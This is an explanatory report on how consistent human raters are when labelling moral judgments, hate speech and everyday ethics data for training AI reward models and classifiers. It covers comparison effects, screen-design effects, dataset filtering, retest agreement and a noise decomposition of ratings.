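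Lemli and Landy expected a weaker effect than if each person had seen only one programme, because people who had already seen one could compare the next with it. Most raters can make similar comparisons, since they work through a batch of cases one by one.

### Worse is easier to say than less bad

The direction of a comparison also affects judgments. In *Reluctance to Downplay*, Geiser, Silver and Small (2025) report seven experiments with 6,075 American adults, who judged two wrongs to be further apart when they moved from the lesser wrong to the worse one than when they moved the other way.

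In one experiment, people set prison sentences for pairs of crimes, such as the armed robbery of one shop and of several. Those who started with the single robbery gave it 9.8 years on average and then gave the series 14.4. Those who started with the series gave it 11.9 years and then gave the single robbery 10.6, so the gap was 1.3 years instead of 4.6. Across all the pairs, people gave both crimes the same sentence 23% of the time when the lesser one came first and 63% of the time when the worse one did. This might be partly because a prison sentence can always go up but can't go below zero. However, a weaker form of the effect also appeared on an eleven-point scale where most people started above the midpoint and so had more room to move down than up.

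Showing both crimes at once didn't remove the effect. When 593 people saw pairs side by side, "both deserve the same" made up 35% of answers to "Which should be punished more severely?" and 60% of answers to "Which should be punished less severely?" The questions are logically equivalent, because if one crime deserves more punishment, the other deserves less.

Geiser and colleagues argue that people don't want to seem to excuse a crime, because calling one killing less bad than three can sound like calling it not very bad. In support, they found that the wording changed the share of equal punishments by 25 percentage points for school shootings and 23 for sexual assaults, but only about 4 for bar fights and dented cars. The effect was also larger for judgments that reflect on a person's character.

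People drew far fewer distinctions about wrongness than about punishment. They called the two crimes equally wrong 77% of the time when asked which was more wrong, and 85% of the time when asked which was less wrong. If raters had to pick the more wrongful crime in pairs like these, without a tie option, they would usually be choosing between crimes they considered equally wrong. A developer who asks "Which answer is less harmful?" may also get more ties than one who asks "Which is more harmful?"

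### How developers turn choices into scores

A reward model has to give each answer a number, but a rater who compares two answers supplies only a winner. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the kidney researchers also used to estimate how much weight each person gave to a patient's features. It gives every item a score and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference between their scores, through what mathematicians call the logistic function:

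chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, raters choose A half the time. They choose A 73% of the time if its score is one point higher, and 88% of the time if it is two points higher. During training, the developer adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

The model assumes that each item has one score, whatever it is compared with. So if raters prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by three to one, it predicts that they will prefer A to C by nine to one. The scores also have no natural zero, because adding ten points to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons alone can therefore show that a war crime is worse than a prank, but not whether the prank is acceptable.

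When judgments reverse between joint and separate evaluation, a single wrongness score for each factory can't fit both. Factory A would need a higher score than B to match the separate ratings and a lower one to match the comparison. A developer who collected only comparisons wouldn't notice, because one score for each factory would fit those choices. The error would appear later, when someone used the scores to judge factory A alone, and it could also appear when A is compared with a third factory that draws attention to a different feature.

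Comparisons of AI answers seem fairly consistent when they are checked only against other comparisons. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate students compare all 15 pairs of answers in each set of six. Two students judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers varied widely in quality and on 33.2% when the answers were similar.

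The researchers counted how many of the 30 verdicts on a set would have to change to give one coherent ranking. The average was 2.2 for the varied answers and 6.5 for the similar ones. Pairs with conflicting verdicts account for 2.2 and 5.0 of these changes, since each such pair needs at least one. Circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can therefore explain only a few of the changes.

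Feng and colleagues think that AI models judging such answers apply different criteria to different pairs. When a model first wrote one set of criteria for each question and used it for every pair, conflicts between its judgments in the two orders fell by 16%.

### How often do ratings and choices conflict?

An influential early comparison reported that they conflict about 60% of the time. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for answers written by a small language model and, independently, choices between pairs of the same answers. Raters could call a pair equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into choices, so that a 5 beat a 4. For 500 human comparisons, the results were:

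| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices agreed | 40.6% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| They gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

So most of the conflict comes from ties. Two answers that both deserve a 6 can still differ enough for a rater to prefer one. The reversals are more worrying because they make up a third of the pairs for which both methods produced a winner.

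Even so, the change of method may not be the main cause of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's choices matched the majority of three others who used the same method, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table the same way gives 40.6 plus half of 45, or about 63%. Ratings therefore matched choices about as well as one person's choices matched other people's. The comparison is rough because the two figures pool the raters' answers differently, but it suggests that much of the reported 60% is ordinary disagreement between people.

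Bansal and colleagues give a better reason to think the method matters. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both from an AI rater, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by choosing between answers, the model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the model trained on choices lost its advantage, with an improvement of 4.3 points against 5 for the other. The training on choices left out ties, which made up nearly half of the AI rater's comparisons.

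Later studies that asked narrower questions have found closer agreement. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), Bradley-Terry scores from people's choices between texts had a rank correlation of 0.85 with experts' direct ratings on one dataset. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected both kinds of judgment from experts on aesthetics. Individual experts' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. The experts also used the five-point rating scale very differently, with one giving the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and another 81%.

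None of these three studies is about moral verdicts. Lemli and Landy also warn that in experiments on choices and ratings, people usually choose with both options in view but rate them one at a time. A conflict between choices and ratings could therefore come from the form of the answer or from whether people saw the options together.

### Is it better to compare?

Comparison sometimes plainly corrects a mistake. Hsee (1998) found that when people each saw only one set of dishes, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more, which makes sense because its owner could throw the broken pieces away. Likewise, people who rated a prank as harshly as a war crime were missing something that a comparison would have supplied.

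The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that comparing options always improves judgment. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) explains his argument that people with full information can still be biased, because the feature that stands out in a comparison may not be the one that matters. The post suggests that the bigger dictionary could be worse most of the time, since finding a word in it takes longer. In an example closer to ethics, a candidate for Congress who would create 1,000 jobs and has no criminal record tends to do better when each candidate is judged alone, while one who would create 5,000 jobs but has a conviction for a minor crime tends to do better when the two are compared. Comparing them may help voters judge what 1,000 jobs is worth, or the larger number may distract them from a good reason for distrust.

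A comparison can also make an act look better or worse for reasons unrelated to the act itself. The shopper who kept ten pounds looks almost innocent next to a burglar, but rather shabby next to a customer who drove back to return the money. Neither of them was part of her situation, so a rater who wants to know whether she did wrong may do better to consider her act alone.

Comparing cases does not always bring raters closer together. In the first train experiment, three quarters of people agreed on diverting the train when they saw that case alone, but no option got a majority when they saw both cases. Seeing both meant choosing among three options instead of two, which made a split more likely. But Barak-Corren and colleagues also raise the possibility that joint evaluation polarises moral judgment, because each person may become more principled while the group divides over which principle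 to follow.

Whether to collect comparisons or judgments of single cases should depend on what the model will do. A model that picks the better of two draft replies is comparing them, so comparisons are natural training data for it. A model that decides whether a single post breaks the rules, or tells someone whether to return the ten pounds, needs labels for cases judged alone. If a developer wants to use one kind of label for the other job, some raters should judge a sample of cases both ways, some days apart, and repeat part of each task unchanged. This would show how often the same person's ratings and choices conflict, beyond how often their answers change when they repeat the same task.

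## How reliable are labels for hate speech and toxic comments?

Raters nearly always agree that an ordinary post is harmless, but they agree much less about which posts are hateful. When people labeled disputed posts a second time after two weeks, about a quarter of the labels changed.

Hate speech and toxicity labels have more published agreement figures than any other labels that involve a value judgment. Researchers knew in the 2010s that disagreement was a problem. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) cites work from that time by Ross and colleagues on the "exceedingly high levels" of disagreement. The causes it lists include inconsistent definitions, ambiguous posts, and differences in what raters perceive as hateful.

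### From 93% agreement to hardly any

More recent reliability figures cover almost the whole possible range. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had three raters sort each of 240,000 random tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. In *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), one group of raters decided whether comments were hate speech as Malta's Criminal Code defines it, while another answered a series of narrower questions. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) asked people whether posts were offensive. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) had psychologists judge whether news passages and Reddit posts stigmatized people with a mental health condition.

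| Texts | Raters | Options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 3 per language or country | Hateful, offensive, neutral | All three agreed on 93.4% |
| Comments, legal definition | 24 in total across both groups | Yes or no | Fleiss' kappa 0.54 |
| Comments, narrower questions | 24 in total across both groups | Several, later converted to yes or no | Fleiss' kappa 0.69 |
| Disputed posts | 16 | Offensive or not | Pairs agreed on 68.3%, kappa 0.05 |
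| Texts on mental health | 3 at a time | Stigma or no stigma | 66%, AC1 0.40 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

The random tweets have the highest agreement mainly because hate is rare. On average, only 0.7% of them were hateful, and the highest figure, in India, was 1.7%. The raters disagreed on 6.6% of tweets, over nine times as many as they labelled hateful, so in principle every hateful label could have come from a two-to-one vote. The 93.4% agreement rate therefore mostly reflects agreement on tweets that weren't hateful.

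Tonneau and colleagues' practice rounds are more informative. Before starting, the raters labelled batches of 100 posts from existing hate speech datasets until their alpha reached 0.7. That is respectable, but it may slightly overstate their agreement, because they stopped at the first batch that reached the threshold and may have done so partly by chance.

Abercrombie and colleagues did the opposite and picked posts that had divided earlier raters, which helps to explain their kappa of 0.05.

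Most datasets fall between these extremes, because builders can't afford to label thousands of harmless posts to find a few hateful ones. Many search for posts containing known "hate words", while Rahman and colleagues used classifiers to find likely candidates. About 14% of the posts they labelled were hateful, and they mention an earlier dataset in which 31% were. These choices affect both how hard the posts are to label and how rare the hateful label is, so two teams with equally careful raters could publish very different reliability figures.

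### What counts as hate?

Under Tonneau and colleagues' guidelines, a political group can be a target of hate, and one of their examples of a hateful tweet is "Greens are vermin". Political hate made up 66% of all hate in the German sample. If they had limited hate speech to attacks on race, religion, gender and the like, up to two thirds of the German tweets labeled hateful would have lost that label, even if no rater had changed their mind about a tweet.

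The Maltese results suggest that the form of the definition matters too. Raters who applied the legal definition in one step reached a kappa of 0.54. The others recorded separately whether a comment was negative, whether it targeted a minority and whether it contained a suggestion or a threat. When the researchers counted comments that met all three conditions as hate speech, the kappa for this group was 0.69.

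Part of that gain may come from raters no longer making the final decision. They can agree more easily on whether a comment contains a threat than on whether it is hateful. The second method also changes what the label means, since a vicious insult with no threat or suggestion wouldn't count as hateful.

Labels also depend on who the raters are. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) found that labels from different English-speaking countries matched on 79% of posts, significantly less often than labels from randomly formed groups.

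### One new rater

The psychologists in the stigma study knew the subject well, but still disagreed often. Their 66% appears to be an average over pairs of raters, who agreed on 61%, 69% and 69% of texts. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so an average of 66% means that all three agreed on only about half of the texts:

0.49 + (0.51 × 1/3) = 0.66

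In the second of four rounds, all three raters gave the same answer on 62% of 120 texts. In the third, a doctoral student replaced a professor, and all three agreed on 39% of 150 texts. The two raters who stayed agreed with each other 68% of the time in the second round and 69% in the third, so almost all of the drop came from the change of rater.

The newcomer saw stigma in 67% of the texts, while the other two saw it in 30% and 25%. Even if the newcomer had flagged every text that the other two flagged, they would still have disagreed on 37% and 42% of the texts. The actual figures were about 45% for both, so most of the disagreement was about how much it takes for a text to count as stigmatising.

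The difference could be due to rater severity, but one round can't show that it would last. The third round also introduced a rule that texts which only discuss or criticise stigma don't count. A rater who overlooked this rule would flag far too many texts, but could correct the mistake after a short conversation. Baes and colleagues settled the disagreements by discussion and revised their guidelines, so the final labels don't depend on a simple vote.

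### Do raters agree with themselves?

Researchers rarely check whether raters label the same text the same way twice. In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main online archive of research on language technology, which then held more than 80,000 papers. Only 56 reported how often raters repeated their own labels. Many of the others didn't collect any labels, but 56 is still a tiny number. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and just one was about abusive language.

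Even those 56 papers may overstate how consistent raters are. Fifteen didn't give enough information to work out the delay between the first and second ratings. In most of the others, raters repeated items in the same session, when they could remember their answers. Two papers tested different delays, one of them up to a month, and both found that raters became less consistent as the delay grew.

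Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test, with two weeks between rounds. They chose 50 items for each of four tasks, all with high disagreement in the original datasets. Thirty people started and 16 completed both rounds of every task.

| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is the post offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
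| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |

An earlier study by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%, for hate speech over a similar delay.

On the offensive posts, people matched their own earlier labels only six percentage points more often than they matched a stranger's. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.27 for self-agreement and 0.05 between raters. These averages imply that two sets of labels would have matched about 65% of the time by chance, because one of the two answers was much more common. The kidney researchers also found a gap of about six points when they compared agreement between models of the same person with agreement between models of different people.

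All the raters were inconsistent, not just a few careless ones. Across all four tasks, the most consistent rater repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, so removing the worst few would barely help. The problem also extends beyond value judgments, since people were slightly less consistent about whether one sentence follows from another than about whether a post is offensive. Some of the inconsistency in both tasks may come from inattention or from texts that are hard to interpret.

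A change rate of 26% is well above the 14% of verdicts that reversed in the dilemma study, but the comparison is unfair to the hate speech raters because they had no "neither" option and the researchers had picked the posts because people disagreed about them. The 26% is therefore a poor guide to typical posts. On random tweets, almost all of which are harmless, raters would surely agree with their own earlier labels much more often.

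Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would separate differences of opinion from ambiguous or difficult items. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their categories didn't predict either kind of agreement. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 on the offensive posts, so the poor results may reflect the difficulty of classifying the items as much as a flaw in the idea.

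### The same tweets on five different screens

In the stigma study, the raters changed between rounds. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) instead varied the screen on which raters entered their labels. They randomly assigned 917 Americans to one of five screen designs, and each person labelled up to 50 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. In each design, three people labelled each of the 3,000 tweets.

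| Design | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offence first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offence | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offence, then all for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that this design is also the most common, because it needs the fewest clicks. Its raters could tick whichever boxes applied, so they may have ticked one and moved on, whereas raters using the other designs had to answer each question separately.

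Raters also labelled more tweets as hateful when the question about hate came first, but only by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues that found a much larger difference, 46.6% against 39.3%. According to an abstract for the 2024 *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, run by Germany's statistics office, Destatis, raters in all five designs were less likely to apply either label to tweets later in their batch, so tiredness may contribute to the effect of question order.

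Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalysed the labels and found that the variance in the percentages between designs was 13 to 15 times what sampling 3,000 tweets would produce by itself. Some of the extra variance must come from the raters, since each design had its own group of about 180 people. Still, a researcher who used one design and reported the usual margin of error, under two percentage points, would be overconfident about how much hate speech the tweets contained.

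The majority labels for individual tweets also varied between designs. Alpha was 0.63 to 0.74 for most pairs of designs on offensive language, but only 0.48 to 0.60 on hate speech. Some of this variation probably came from the change of raters rather than the screens, since a majority of three people can easily change when three others replace them. Nobody ran the same design twice with new raters, which would have shown how much.

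### Do the differences carry over to trained models?

Kern and colleagues trained a separate version of BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each design, repeating the training ten times to average out random variation. They tested the models on 750 new tweets, using labels from all five designs. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful tweets that a model identifies and the share of other tweets that it correctly passes. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4% depending on the training design. For offensive language, it ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%, and the single screen gave the worst result.

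The models' hate speech labels agreed with each other (alphas of 0.75 to 0.84) more than the raters' majority labels did, which fits the idea that random errors partly cancel out in training. The models also did no better on test labels from the design they were trained on than on labels from the other designs, so they don't seem to have learned the quirks of a particular screen very closely.

On one of the two measures of performance, scores varied more with the screen design used to collect the test labels than with the one used to collect the training labels. A developer who changes the screen between two versions of a benchmark could therefore see the same model's score rise or fall.

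### A moral verdict or a rule?

Labelling hate speech often requires the same kind of thinking as judging whether somebody did wrong. The definition that Reiter and colleagues used covers language "intended to be derogatory, to humiliate, or to insult" members of a group, so a rater has to guess what the writer intended, usually from a single tweet. Tonneau and colleagues found replies that may well have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the conversation. Someone judging the shopper with the extra ten pounds has a similar problem if the description doesn't say whether she meant to go back.

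But a rater may also be applying a rule she doesn't agree with. Tonneau and colleagues told their raters to follow the written guidelines strictly. Ruth would have to label "Greens are vermin" as hateful even if she thought it was a silly joke. If a cruel message to a grieving parent didn't attack the parent for belonging to a group, she would have to label it as merely offensive, even if she thought it was far worse than that.

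If two raters apply the same rule and give different labels, one of them may have misread it, or the rule may have a gap that the team can fix. But Ruth and her neighbour are giving their own moral opinions about the shopper, and no guideline can settle which of them is right. High agreement under strict guidelines is therefore weak evidence that people would agree if asked for their own moral opinions. To use hate speech labels as a record of moral views, a developer needs to know whether the instructions asked for the raters' opinions or for a decision under somebody else's policy.

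## How far do raters agree in datasets built to teach machines everyday ethics?

Agreement is hard to measure in most of these datasets, because their builders either removed the cases that divided people or had only one person label most cases. When three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas, including the hard ones, all three chose the same action in about half of them.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS benchmark, which has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, character, well-being and everyday right and wrong. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) presented a collection of 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) described the Commonsense Norm Bank, which merges parts of both with other datasets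 and was used to train Delphi, a model that judges situations described to it.

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) contains 1,360 dilemmas written by the language model GPT-4. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), three people judged adapted versions of 100 of them.

| Dataset | What raters decided | Options | Raters per item | Agreement | Contested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
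| ETHICS, short everyday cases | Whether the narrator clearly shouldn't have done it | Yes or no | 5 | At least 4 of 5, by design | Removed |
| ETHICS, Reddit posts | Whether the poster was in the wrong | Wrong or not wrong | At least 100 votes | At least 95%, by design | Removed, with about 1,000 kept in a separate set |
| Social Chemistry 101 | What judgment a written rule expresses | Five, from very bad to very good | Usually 1, but 50 for 400 rules | None reported | Kept, with a guess at how many people agree |
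| Commonsense Norm Bank | Nothing new | Converted from the source datasets | As in the sources | As in the sources | As in the sources |
| DailyDilemmas | No verdict, since the dilemmas have no set answer | – | – | – | Contested on purpose |
| 100 adapted DailyDilemmas | Which action to take | Two actions | 3 | Kappa 0.32 to 0.36 | Settled by majority vote |

The labelling procedures for these datasets didn't have raters judge the same items again, so the labels can't show how often raters would have changed their answers.

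### Agreement as an entry requirement

ETHICS includes an example similar to the shopper who kept the extra ten pounds. It reads "She got too much change from the clerk and knowingly left", and a model has to predict whether words such as "dishonest" describe her.

For the short everyday cases, crowdworkers wrote pairs of scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. Five other workers then labelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of them agreed.

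Other parts of ETHICS used different thresholds. All three raters had to agree on whether a character trait fitted a scenario. When raters ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were, a majority of the seven raters was enough. For longer cases, ETHICS used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, keeping only those where at least 95% of the votes agreed. Most of these votes were upvotes on other people's comments, so the voters had read at least one verdict before giving their own.

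Agreement in the released data is therefore high because the researchers removed scenarios on which raters disagreed too much. The number of scenarios removed would be more informative, but the researchers report only the thresholds and the number of examples that remained.

In one check with new raters, ten people in India labelled each short test case, and their majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than cultural differences. The majority still disagreed with about one label in 16, even though the cases were chosen for being clear. Individual raters probably disagreed more often, because a majority verdict leaves out minority votes.

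### What gets through a filter

Suppose that 80% of people call an act wrong, and that a dataset builder asks three of them at random. The chance that all three give the same answer is:

0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.512 + 0.008 = 0.52

If 80% of people would call a case "wrong" and 20% "not wrong", a filter that requires three randomly chosen raters to agree will keep the case about half the time. When the case is kept, its label is nearly always "wrong", but about once in 65 times (0.008 / 0.52) it is "not wrong", because all three raters happened to come from the minority.

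The next table repeats this calculation for other cases, and for a rule that four out of five raters must agree.

| Share who call the act wrong | Passes 3 of 3 | Labels against the majority | Passes 4 of 5 | Labels against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | Under 0.1% | 98% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 52% | 1.5% | 74% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 28% | 23% | 42% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% | No majority | 38% | No majority |

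Both filters favour clear cases, but neither removes all the contested ones. More than a third of evenly divided cases would pass the four-out-of-five rule, and nothing in the dataset would distinguish them from clear cases. This probably happened less often in ETHICS, because the writers were trying to produce clear cases.

The filter also makes raters look more unanimous than they are. If the builder publishes only unanimous labels, the recorded agreement is 100%. But if 80% of people call an act wrong, a fourth rater would match its published label only about 79% of the time:

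(0.985 × 0.8) + (0.015 × 0.2) = 0.79

The first product covers cases labelled "wrong", and the second covers the few labelled "not wrong". The first three raters agreed because the builder had removed the cases where they disagreed, and no rater had changed their mind.

Filtering is reasonable if the aim is to check that a model labels kicking a dog as wrong, but less helpful if the model also has to identify cases where people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with the Reddit posts they had set aside, on which votes had split between 40% and 60%. Given one contested post and one clear post, the models were less certain about the contested one only 56% to 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Those were early language models such as BERT, so the scores don't show what current models can do, but they do show that a model can learn the answers people agree on without reliably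 identifying the cases where they disagree.

### Labels that record somebody else's judgment

Forbes and colleagues gave crowdworkers a one-line situation, often the title of a Reddit post or an advice column, and asked them to write rules of thumb about it. The researchers didn't filter out controversial opinions. A rater, usually someone other than the rule's writer, then broke each rule into an action and a judgment.

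For the main moral question, raters chose the option that "best matches the RoT's original judgment" of the action, where RoT stands for rule of thumb. The five options ran from "very bad" through "expected/OK" to "very good". Under the instructions, raters had to record what the rule's writer meant, regardless of their own views. If the rule was "It's fine to keep extra change", a rater had to choose "expected/OK" even if she considered keeping it theft.

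Ruth next had to estimate what portion of people probably agree, choosing from five answers that ranged from under 1% to over 90%. Forbes and colleagues meant this question to let raters signal disagreement, so that the dataset could include controversial opinions, marked as controversial. But Ruth might think that keeping the money is wrong and also believe that most people would see nothing wrong with it, in which case an honest guess about other people would not show her own view.

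Labels in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus record which moral concerns a tweet expresses, such as care or loyalty, so they too differ from raters' own verdicts.

Social Chemistry has about 365,000 sets of labels for its 292,000 rules, so most rules have only one set, and agreement can't be measured on those. The labels came from 137 people, an average of about 2,700 sets each, so one unusual rater could affect thousands of labels.

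For 400 of the rules, 50 people each supplied labels. Forbes and colleagues used these labels to look for demographic differences but didn't report an agreement coefficient such as kappa. Women and people in more urban areas gave slightly higher estimates of how many people would agree. Raters with more education chose slightly kinder judgments for the same actions. That effect was tiny, but it shouldn't exist if raters are only recording what a rule says, so their own opinions may have influenced some labels.

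### 1.7 million judgments from far fewer decisions

The Commonsense Norm Bank is much bigger than its sources, but Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected no new verdicts for it and kept the existing labels unchanged. They say in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that they had no direct access to the original raters.

About 87% of the items come from Social Chemistry, or roughly five items per rule. Some give the same action with more of its context, and others turn it into a question. A program also reversed the rules, for example by changing "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labeling the new statement as one people disagree with. One misread rule could therefore produce several wrong labels, and the number of items greatly overstates the independent evidence about what people think.

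The reversed rules also make people look more consistent than they are, because a program fills in the second answer from the first. The resulting pairs can't contain a contradiction like the one Ruth once gave, when she called keeping the change neither wrong nor permissible.

Delphi matched 92.8% of the labels on items held back from its training, which is good evidence that it learned the dataset. The result is weaker evidence that Delphi would match people's own verdicts that often, because most of the labels record the judgment expressed in a rule of thumb.

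### The same three people, two kinds of question

Chiu and colleagues wanted dilemmas with no definitive right answer, unlike the scenarios in ETHICS. In one, a friend has gone to great trouble to cook you a dish you dislike, and you have to decide whether to eat it. Their main human check tested whether the dilemmas were realistic. They compared 90 of them with similar Reddit posts, judged about half to be a close match, and reached a kappa of 0.53 on which ones matched. That kappa measures agreement about whether the dilemmas resemble the posts, not about what someone should do in them.

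Shafiei and colleagues rewrote 100 dilemmas in the third person, removed demographic clues, and collected the missing verdicts. Three raters chose between the two actions, first from the dilemma alone and then after reading a bad consequence of each. They also said which action was better for one person in the story, regardless of whether it was right.

In one dilemma, a teacher sees a close friend on the staff bullying students and must report the friend or stay silent. A rater can see immediately that silence is better for the friend and still be unsure whether the teacher should speak up.

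| Question | Agreement between pairs of raters | Dilemmas on which all three agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action, before reading the consequences? | 65% to 68% | 49 | 0.32 |
| Which action, after reading them? | 66% to 69% | 52 | 0.36 |
| Which action is better for the person described? | 94% to 98% | 94 | 0.92 |

The third column follows from the paper's figures for each pair of raters, because all three pairs match on a unanimous dilemma and only one pair matches on a split one.

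The people, the stories and the number of options were the same in every row, so confusing stories or careless raters are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement about what to do. Someone who hadn't followed the story about the bully would have struggled to say who gained from silence. The raters seem to have understood the situations and still reached different moral verdicts. The comparison is imperfect, because careless reading may affect answers to easy questions less than answers to hard ones. Each person also answered only once, so some of the disagreement may be due to individuals' answers varying from one occasion to another.

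Reading the consequences made the raters agree on only three more dilemmas. This suggests that imagining different outcomes wasn't the main reason they disagreed, although people who have just written down an answer may be reluctant to change it.

Shafiei and colleagues settled every split by majority vote. In their main analysis, they tested whether a model treats people differently when it has to work out their race and gender from a puzzle. They sensibly used the question about who benefits for this, because they needed a dependable way to tell whether a decision had gone against somebody. But it would be a poor substitute for a moral label, because in 64 of the 100 dilemmas the person described plays a bad role, like the bullying teacher, and the right action isn't the one that benefits them. The narrower questions about the Maltese comments had a similar drawback.

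Three raters per dilemma are also too few to show which dilemmas are contested. We'd expect unanimity on 52 out of 100 if every dilemma divided the public 80 to 20. We'd also expect it if everybody agreed on 36 dilemmas and the other 64 were even splits, since three raters will agree by chance on a quarter of even splits, which adds 16. In the first case, hardly any of the unanimous labels would go against the majority. In the second, 16 of the 52 would come from chance agreement on evenly split dilemmas.

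Fifty raters per dilemma would easily distinguish these situations. The 400 heavily labelled rules in Social Chemistry come closest to this, and researchers still use them. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) combined them with the raters' gender, age and income. Those details had to be requested from the dataset's creators because the public version omits them. But the raters were interpreting rules and guessing what other people think. To measure how far people agree about everyday ethics, someone would need to ask 50 people what they themselves think the teacher should do, and publish every answer.

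## How can passing inconsistency be told apart from lasting disagreement?

The most direct way to tell them apart is to have the same raters judge the same cases more than once. Asking 50 people about a case once shows how their verdicts split, but not how many would give the same verdict a week later. Rough calculations from existing retests suggest that passing inconsistency accounts for about a third of the disagreement over hard moral dilemmas and about four fifths of the disagreement over disputed offensive posts.

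### Four parts of a rating

Suppose raters score the shopper who kept the extra ten pounds from 1 (fine) to 7 (very wrong), and Ruth gives her a 6. Statisticians can treat that number as a sum:

rating = case average + rater severity + stable personal difference + occasion noise

The case average is what raters in general would give the shopper, say 4. Ruth rates everything half a point more harshly than other people do, which is her severity. She also once worked on a till and had to make up any shortfall from her own pay, so she is always another point harsher about this case. She slept badly, which adds the last half point. Her rating is therefore 4 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 6.

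Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized similar distinctions in their 2021 book *Noise*. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) explains that what they call level noise is a difference in judges' overall severity, while pattern noise comes from judges valuing different things. The book divides pattern noise into a stable part, which corresponds to Ruth's feelings about tills, and a passing part, called occasion noise. "Noise" is an awkward word for the stable part when the judgments are moral, because Ruth may have a good reason for her view.

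Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and others developed from the 1960s, turns this kind of sum into a method of measurement. Researchers estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, rather than lumping all error together. This is easiest in a fully crossed design, in which every rater judges every case. In *A generalizability study of the medical judgment vignettes interview*, for instance, two scorers marked 29 students' answers to the same three stories, so the researchers could tell whether low marks came from a harsh scorer or a weak student. In a study of moral labels, the cases take the place of the students.

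### Why one answer per case isn't enough

If many people each rate many cases once, a researcher can estimate that the shopper's average rating is 4 and that Ruth rates cases half a point more harshly than average. That leaves 1.5 points of her rating of 6 unexplained. She might always be that much harsher about the shopper, or she might just have been in a bad mood. Adding more raters or more cases wouldn't settle which, as long as Ruth rates the shopper only once.

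Asking her about the shopper again would help. If she gives a 5 the next week, the one-point change can't come from the case, her severity or her history with tills, because those were the same both times.

The same reasoning works for a whole dataset. Take some invented ratings whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 4.0. When the parts are independent of each other, their variances add up, so the researcher can find them one at a time:

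1. The averages for different cases vary by 2.0.
2. The averages for different raters vary by 0.4, which is severity.
3. That leaves 1.6, a mixture of stable personal differences and occasion noise.
4. When raters repeat a case, the average squared difference between their two answers is 1.4. Both answers contain occasion noise, so half of this, 0.7, is the occasion noise in one answer.
5. Subtracting 0.7 from 1.6 leaves 0.9 for stable personal differences.

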